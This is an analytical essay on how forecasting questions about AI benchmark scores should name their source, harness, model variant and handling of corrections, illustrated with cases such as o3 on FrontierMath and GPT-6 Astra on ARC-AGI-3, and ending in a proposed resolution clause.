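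Under the credible-reports rule, a trader who wanted yes could argue that OpenAI's announcement was a credible report of a score above 20%, and that a lower score from a different setup doesn't cancel it. A trader who wanted no could answer that even Epoch AI's lead mathematician had declined to vouch for the score, and that the publicly available o3 scored half the threshold in its only test. The first argument fits a rule that any credible report can satisfy, while the second is stronger if the rule requires experts to agree.

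The answer can also depend on when the question is resolved. Suppose the question ranked Epoch AI as its first source and credible reports as its second. It would have resolved to yes based on credible reports through April 17, then to no from April 18, when Epoch AI's score was available. A creator who resolved the question early, as happened with the o3-mini markets, would have paid the wrong side.

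### What the wordings left unsaid

The markets differ in how much they specified besides the source:

| Market | Harness | Model variant | Set of problems | Date of publication | If no score appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3's score | Tools allowed, highest setting counts | Released o3 | Not specified | Within two weeks of release | Creator decides |
| Tier 4 in 2025 | Epoch AI's, single attempt | Any | Tier 4 | Unclear for late tests | Not specified |
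| Top score in 2025 | "Realistic deployment constraints" | Any | Standard benchmark or closest version | Unclear for late tests | 25.2% stands |
| Best performance in 2025 (AI Digest) | Any scaffold within the cost limit | Any | Original problems, but only in a comment | Unclear for late tests | Best guess, but only in a comment |
| Above 30% before 2026 | Any automated method | Any | Not specified | Before January 1, 2026 | No |

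The most important omission in the o3 question is the model variant. If "o3" means the model OpenAI released, the 25.2% doesn't count, because it belongs to the preview. Epoch AI's 10% is then the only eligible score available by April 30, so the question also resolves to no under the highest-figure rule. The creator of the Manifold market on o3 saw this problem and explicitly excluded the December score.

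The harness matters most when a question's rules allow scores from anyone. One market's phrase "realistic deployment constraints" might rule out OpenAI's "aggressive" setup for o3, but the market also allowed systems that run for a week or more, so a trader could reasonably have defended either answer.

Few question creators planned for changes to the benchmark. In June 2026, Epoch AI released a version of FrontierMath that addresses errors in 42% of the problems, according to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. A question that names only "FrontierMath" and runs past that date could refer to either version. For the 2025 survey, Lifland told a trader that he would use the original problems and would guess from public information if Epoch AI didn't provide separate results. The 2026 rules instead switch to the updated problems.

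An evaluator can also publish more than one score for the same model. Epoch AI's score for o3 was about 10% in April 2025, and its highest is now 18.7%, possibly because Epoch AI raised its token limit. Both scores are below 20%, but if the threshold were 15%, a question that named Epoch AI as its source would resolve no in April and yes later, and its creator would have to decide which date counts.

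Sometimes a market settles before its source publishes a result. Manifold also ran the AI Digest question as a contest for cash prizes, but shut down all such contests in early 2025. It settled this one on February 12 by splitting the payout among the answer ranges, as it explained to traders. The range from 65% to 100% received 38% of the payout, and the range that contained AI Digest's eventual answer received 12%.

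## Which score a forecasting question should trust

The best source for a forecasting question depends on what the question is meant to measure. A developer's score may be the best evidence of a model's maximum capability, but it is a poor guide for comparing models from different companies. An independent evaluator can settle that comparison by giving every model the same test, but its scores may understate what each model can do.

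Question authors who ask for the correct score still have to choose which score they mean. Metaculus assumes in its *Question Approval Checklist* that a question is about the "true answer" and not about the named source, unless the author stresses otherwise. This works for one of its examples, whether 2021 would be the hottest year on record according to NASA, because NASA and other agencies are trying to measure the same thing. A benchmark score has no true value until someone fixes the harness and the model variant, so GPT-6 Astra's 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 are both correct.

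Relying strictly on the named source can also produce the wrong answer. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a question about whether North Korea would launch a missile by a certain date. North Korea did, but the rules required confirmation from the US Department of Defense, which never came, so the question resolved no. A benchmark question can fail in the same way if it names an evaluator that never tests the model.

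### The developer's score

The case for using the developer's score has four premises:

1. The question is about what the model can do, so a score from a poor setup is an underestimate.
2. The developer knows best how to run its own model.
3. The developer publishes first, so the question can resolve on time.
4. Developers seldom publish false scores, because customers and evaluators would eventually notice.

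If all of these hold, waiting for someone else's score only adds delay and error. There is good evidence that developers know how to run their models. OpenAI nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games by using two settings from its own products. It says the original score was low because a generic harness discarded the model's reasoning, and that it had traced a low public score to this problem before. Outright false scores also seem rare, at least on GPQA Diamond, where seven developers' figures were on average only 1.1 points above Epoch AI's.

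But a developer can mislead people with accurate scores, because it chooses the benchmarks, the settings and which rival models to include in its table. According to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*, critics accused xAI of publishing misleading charts for its Grok 3 model. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, reports that OpenAI's launch post for Astra includes the disclaimer "Evaluation scores are the maximum at any effort". The highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high, and customers who choose a lower effort setting may get worse results.

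Forlini also compared archived copies of the post and found that OpenAI kept changing scores after publishing it:

| Figure in OpenAI's post (%) | First copy, September 3 | Later on September 3 | September 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, hallucination rate | 4.2 | 2 | 4.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, hallucination rate | 12.2 | 9.4 | 12.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ExploitBench (cybersecurity) | 5.5 | 11.5 | 11.5, under review |
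| GPT-5.6 Sol, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83 | 80.5 | 83 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 87.8 | 78 | 83 |

On the 41 private Tier 4 problems, Fable 5.1's three scores correspond to 36, 32 and 34 solved problems. Astra's score stayed at 97.6%, so its lead over Fable 5.1 went from 9.8 points to 19.6 and then to 14.6. A question about whether Astra led by at least 15 points would have resolved no with Fable 5.1's first score, yes with the second and no with the third.

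OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations have noise of a few percentage points, and that it made the changes to give its best estimate of the available model's performance. Some changes helped a competitor by raising two Claude models' scores on a healthcare benchmark. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, considers late changes normal but wants companies to report what they changed. Without that information, outsiders can't tell a corrected mistake from a rerun that happened to go better. Two Stanford researchers found that Astra's system card didn't even give the number of questions in its hallucination test.

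The developer also decides whether to publish a score at all. OpenAI released o3 without a FrontierMath score, which left Manifold's question about that score without its main source.

### The independent score

An independent evaluator usually has less to gain from a high score than the developer does. It tests many models in a similar, documented setup, and normally tests the version that customers can buy. Forecasters who disagree about one of Epoch AI's scores can often look up the settings and even individual answers, whereas a developer may publish only a number in a table. These are reasons to trust the independent score even if the evaluator's setup isn't the best, as long as the evaluator chose it without regard to which model would benefit.

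A setup can still unintentionally disadvantage some models. Epoch AI points out that Anthropic offers only some of its features through the widely used Chat Completions format. An evaluator that runs the same code for every company's models may therefore get a lower score for Claude than Anthropic would. Many such differences are small, but they can add up over the whole test.

For some models, an independent score is missing or hard to interpret. Public evaluators couldn't test Claude Mythos 5. Vals AI did test Claude Fable 5, but *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that the model ranked second on GPQA Diamond when fallback answers were included and 94th when refusals were counted as failures. A forecasting question that named only Vals AI as its source could be resolved with either result.

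Evaluators also correct their scores. Epoch AI found errors in two FrontierMath Tier 4 problems. It corrected one and reran every model that had scored over 10% on Tier 4. It then adjusted the affected scores, with each of the 48 problems worth 2.1 points. Unlike OpenAI with its launch post, Epoch AI explained the changes in a public log and gave the benchmark a new version number.

#### How long independent scores take

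Amin (2026), in *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models*, states that independent verification lags a model's release by "weeks to months", but gives no data for this. Individual cases vary more widely:

| Model and test | Announcement | Independent score | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 on FrontierMath (Epoch AI) | December 20, 2024 | April 18, 2025 | 119 days |
| Claude Fable 5 on the Intelligence Index (Artificial Analysis) | June 9, 2026 | June 9, 2026 | None |
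| GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 (ARC Prize) | September 3, 2026 | September 3, 2026 | None |
| Claude Fable 5 on ARC-AGI (ARC Prize) | June 9, 2026 | ARC Prize declined to test it | No score |
| Claude Mythos 5 (public evaluators) | June 9, 2026 | No access | No score |

An evaluator needs access to the model, then time to run the test and fix any errors. With o3, evaluators spent most of the 119 days waiting for access, because OpenAI didn't release the model until April. Evaluators could publish same-day scores for Fable 5 and Astra because the developers gave them access before launch. Artificial Analysis says it "supported Anthropic with pre-release evaluation" of Fable 5.

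ARC Prize sets itself a limit of 30 days, starting when the developer releases the model or, if the model is already public, when ARC Prize finishes the test. Open-weight models can take evaluators longer. Epoch AI says that finding a provider that runs the model correctly is one of the main reasons these evaluations take so long.

A developer has more reason to offer early access when it expects a good result. Launch-day scores may therefore be more favourable on average than later ones, and a missing score may be a mild sign that the developer expected a poor one.

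### The benchmark maker's score

If a forecasting question is about one particular test, the score measured by the test's makers is the closest match. Someone who writes a question about ARC-AGI-3, for example, presumably means the test as ARC Prize designed it. ARC Prize knows which tasks and rules belong to the test, and it has hidden tasks that nobody else has. It recognises only scores on those hidden tasks as verified. Its policy is also to give people and AI systems the same information and procedure as far as possible, which makes comparisons with human performance fairer.

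Benchmark makers may still have ties to the companies they test. Five AI labs sponsored the development of ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize publishes its donors' names and says that sponsors get no privileged access to the hidden tasks. Staff and board members with an interest in a lab must stay out of decisions about testing it or publishing its results. A panel of academics reviews the testing policy, though not every result. These rules protect well against favouring one donor, but ARC Prize still relies on AI labs for money and early access.

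ARC Prize also chooses which models to test, and it bases each score on a single run, so luck in that run isn't averaged out.

ARC Prize's published results don't always comply with its written testing policy, which limits each run to $10,000. In December 2024, in a statement quoted by Willison (2024), Chollet used this limit to distinguish o3-preview's 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1 from the 87.5% it reached with far more computation. But Astra's cheapest run on ARC-AGI-3 cost $17,332 and its most expensive cost $49,791, and ARC Prize published all twelve scores. A question that counted only scores "obtained under ARC Prize's testing policy" might exclude all twelve, which its author almost certainly wouldn't want.

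### The highest score from anyone

The claim that AI can reach 50% on a benchmark means that at least one system can do it. One genuine success proves this, even if attempts with weaker systems or setups fail. A question about what is possible should therefore count the highest genuine score, no matter who reports it. Forecasters also don't have to wait for a particular evaluator.

If a question resolves on the highest score, it is hard to establish that the score is genuine. Leaked answers, scoring bugs and lucky runs can all raise a score, so the highest one is more likely than the others to contain such an error. Suppose a model's true score is 45%, and results vary around it with a standard deviation of 3 points. One party has about a 5% chance of measuring 50% or more. If ten parties test the model independently, the chance that at least one of them does is 39%. That one result would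 then decide whether the model counts as reaching 50%, even if it is the least carefully checked.

This objection is much weaker when anyone can check the answers. On FrontierMath Erdős, a computer verifies each proof, so a valid proof counts as much from an unknown amateur as from OpenAI. On other benchmarks, the question's author can choose to count only scores that a second party has confirmed, but then forecasters must wait for the confirmation.

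### Matching the source to the aim

None of these sources is best for every question. The table matches them to three common aims:

| What the author wants to know | Source | Setup |
|---|---|---|
| The most a model can do | Highest score confirmed by a second party | Any harness, with a stated cost limit |
| What the public can use | An independent evaluator | Features any customer can turn on, with safeguards active |
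| Which model is ahead | One evaluator or benchmark maker for all the models | The same harness for every model |

For a forecasting question about the most a model can do, ARC Prize's Provider Adapter test of Astra is a good example of a score to trust. The test used features that OpenAI had designed, but ARC Prize ran it on hidden games. A developer's unconfirmed score is weaker evidence, but the question's author may have to accept one for a restricted model like Mythos 5, because excluding restricted models could exclude the most capable ones.

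To find out what the public can use, an evaluator should test the product on sale, including its refusals. OpenAI recommends relying on evaluations that use the same settings as ChatGPT and Codex, because these best match real-world use. That is a strong argument for testing with those settings here, as long as customers can use them too. The question's author also has to decide whether answers from a fallback model count. They should count in a question about what Anthropic's customers get, but not in one about Fable 5 itself.

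Errors that affect all models equally matter less for deciding which model is ahead. A harness that lowers every model's score by five points can change whether one of them passes 50%, but not their order. The June 2026 correction of FrontierMath had a similar effect. According to Digital Applied (2026), a company blog, Epoch AI found that scores rose for all models while the rankings stayed similar.

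Rankings can still change when an evaluator replaces the tests in an index. TNW reported that Astra at launch was five points behind Claude Fable 5.1 on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index. Within days, after two revisions of the index, the two models were level. A question about which model leads an index therefore needs to specify the version of the index.

### From a developer's score to a probability

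Once the question's author has named an evaluator, forecasters have to estimate how far the evaluator's score will be from the developer's. In an invented example, the developer reports that a model scored 54%, and the question resolves yes if an independent evaluator's score is at least 50%.

The forecaster considers two cases. In one, evaluators' scores on this kind of benchmark average 2 points below developers' scores, and the gaps have a standard deviation of 3 points. In the other, they average 8 points lower with a standard deviation of 8. If the gaps follow a bell curve:

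chance of passing = Φ( (expected score − 50) / standard deviation )

Here Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve below z standard deviations. In the small-gap case, the expected score is 52%, so z is 2/3 and the chance of passing is about 75%. In the large-gap case, the expected score is 46%, so z is −4/8 and the chance is about 31%.

The evaluator also has to publish in time. If the chance of that is 80%, and a missing score means no, the forecaster multiplies both results by 0.8. But the author might have chosen another rule for missing scores:

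| If no score appears before the deadline | Small gap: chance of yes (%) | Large gap: chance of yes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The question resolves no | 60 | 25 |
| The author annuls the question | 75 | 31 |
| The developer's score decides | 80 | 45 |

A forecaster can ignore the risk of a missing score if it would annul the question, because annulled questions don't count. If the question instead falls back on the developer's 54%, the 20% chance of a missing score adds to the probability of yes. In the large-gap case, this raises the probability from 25% to 45% without any change in the model.

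If a missing score counts as a no and the forecaster thinks the two cases are equally likely, the overall probability is the average of 60% and 25%, or about 42%.

Real data can inform the choice of numbers. In Epoch AI's GPQA Diamond comparison, the seven developers' gaps averaged 1.1 points with a standard deviation of 1.0, so the small-gap case is already pessimistic for a simple multiple-choice test. SPAR's broader comparison of 194 pairs found an average gap of 5.0 points. If those pairs are independent, its confidence interval implies a standard deviation of about 11 points. With these figures, the expected score is 49% and the chance of passing is about 46% before allowing for a missing score. Mismatched pairs probably widen SPAR's spread, but the result suggests that a four-point margin over the threshold can give little assurance of passing.

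Multiplying by 0.8 assumes that the chance of publication doesn't depend on the score. If developers are more willing to help evaluators when they expect a good result, a published score is more likely to pass, and a forecaster should adjust for that.

### A model resolution clause

This clause is for questions like "Will Model M score at least 50% on Benchmark B by December 31, 2027?" It is meant to measure what a model sold to the public can do by itself in a standard test. E is the chosen evaluator.

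| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Source | E's results page for Benchmark B decides the answer. Statements that E's staff make elsewhere don't count. |
| Benchmark version | Version 2.0, private tasks only. If E tests Model M only on a later version, the first later version on which E publishes a score counts. |
| Harness | E's standard harness, the same for every model, with one attempt per task. If E reports several levels of reasoning effort, the highest score counts. |
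| Model variant | The version of Model M that the public can buy, with its usual safeguards. Refusals and answers from another model count as failures. Previews and internal versions don't count. |
| Cut-off dates | The developer must release Model M by December 31, 2027, and E must publish its score by January 31, 2028. |
| Rounding | The score counts exactly as E publishes it, so 49.9% is not enough. |
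| Fallback | If E publishes no eligible score in time, use the median score from other independent evaluators that meet the conditions on version, model and dates. If there are none, annul the question. |
| Corrections | Use the score on E's page on January 31, 2028, including corrections. Later changes don't reopen the question. |

Parallel Forecast's *Best practices for question writing* lists ambiguity and underspecification as separate ways a question can fail. The name "o3" is ambiguous, so the clause specifies the variant. A question that doesn't mention the harness is underspecified.

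The source has to be a particular page because people from the same organisation may give different figures. TNW noticed that Chollet wrote in a post that Astra scored 66% with the Standard harness, while ARC Prize's table lists 62.7%.

If scores were rounded to the nearest whole percent, 49.5% would be enough to meet the 50% threshold. In the invented example, that would raise the chance of passing from 75% to 80% in the small-gap case and from 31% to 33% in the large-gap case.

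The hardest part is deciding how to handle corrections. Digital Applied says that GPT-5.5 scored roughly 35% on the old version of FrontierMath Tier 4 and about 72.5% on the corrected one. That would be about 17 of 48 problems and 30 of 41, respectively. If the figures are right, the correction alone took the same model past a 50% threshold. Metaculus annulled the FrontierMath Tier 4 part of *What will be the highest scores in these AI benchmarks* but not the parts on three other benchmarks. The correction may be the reason, although the page doesn't give one.

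Under the model clause, GPT-5.5's old score would decide a question that named the old version. Forecasters would know in advance which test they were predicting, but the answer could depend on faulty problems. On May 11, 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that a review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and the corrected version came out on June 12. A question that resolved between those dates would have used scores that Epoch AI expected to replace.

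Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* uses the latest official scores, even if Epoch AI has changed its method. If the scores no longer mean the same thing, the person resolving the question may adjust them or declare the result ambiguous. This flexibility suits a question writer who cares more about the model's ability than about one version of a test, but forecasters also have to predict how that person will judge the scores.

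### The clause applied to o3

Suppose an author had used this clause in December 2024 to ask whether o3 would score at least 20% on FrontierMath by April 30, 2025, with Epoch AI as the evaluator and an extra month allowed for publication. OpenAI's 25.2% would not have counted, because OpenAI measured it in its own setup with a preview of the model. The question would have resolved to no, based on Epoch AI's score of about 10% on April 18.

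In December 2024, the author would have named the version of FrontierMath that existed then, but Epoch AI tested o3 on the larger version from February 2025. Without the provision for later versions, Epoch AI's score would not have counted, and the author would probably have had to annul the question.

The correction rule would also have affected a question with a threshold of 15%. Epoch AI's score of about 10% would have settled it as no at the end of May, and a later rise to 18.7% would not have reopened it.

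If a question's author wanted to know the most that AI could do, "no" might be the wrong answer. OpenAI's score was probably real, which would mean that a system able to solve a quarter of OpenAI's version of the benchmark already existed in December 2024. That author should have used a clause that accepts any harness and any model variant if a second party has confirmed the score. Even that clause would not have produced a "yes" by April, because nobody confirmed OpenAI's 25.2%.

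### The clause applied to GPT-6 Astra

For Astra, the harness matters most. If the question "Will GPT-6 Astra score at least 90% on ARC-AGI-3 by September 30, 2026?" named only the model, the benchmark and ARC Prize as the source, both 62.7% and 99.9% would be eligible, because ARC Prize published both scores, from different harnesses, on the same page on the same day. ARC Prize also tested Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, where the model could write and run code.

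The clause requires a standard harness that is the same for every model, so the Standard harness score of 62.7% applies and the answer is no. The clause would work even if the author had written the question before ARC Prize began reporting two kinds of score, because it describes the harness without naming it. An author who wants to know the most Astra can do should instead allow the developer's context-management features, in which case the answer is yes at every level of reasoning effort.

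With a threshold of 60%, the answer would depend on the reasoning effort. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% at max effort and 59.3% at extra high. Under the clause, the highest score counts, so this question would resolve yes.

ARC Prize's spending limit doesn't affect any of these answers, because the clause refers to the results page, not the testing policy. The changes to OpenAI's launch post don't matter either, because only ARC Prize's scores with the Standard harness count under the clause. OpenAI's draft for journalists gave Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score as 98.6%, the same as ARC Prize's Provider Adapter result at max effort, and the published post gave 99.99%.

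### What the clause costs

The clause is long, and many forecasters will read only the headline. Metaculus advises authors to keep the headline close to the resolution criteria and to remove complicating details that don't make a question more insightful. An author can shorten the clause when the threshold is far from any likely score, as in the question about an 85% score on FrontierMath before 2026, but should keep most of the details when the threshold is near the current best score.

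The clause also makes forecasters wait, because it keeps the question open for corrections until a month after the cut-off date, even if the evaluator publishes on launch day. On a site with betting, traders can't use the money they have staked elsewhere until the question resolves. The question's author could resolve it a week after the score appears, but would then miss later corrections.

The clause also makes the answer depend heavily on one evaluator. E may make a mistake, as Epoch AI possibly did when it measured Llama 4 Maverick below both Meta's and Vals AI's figures on GPQA Diamond. It may also stop running the benchmark, or its staff may bet on a score before they publish it. If E consistently scores one company's models too low, every question that names E will have the same bias. Using the median of several evaluators from the start would reduce this dependence, but many models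 have only one independent score or none.
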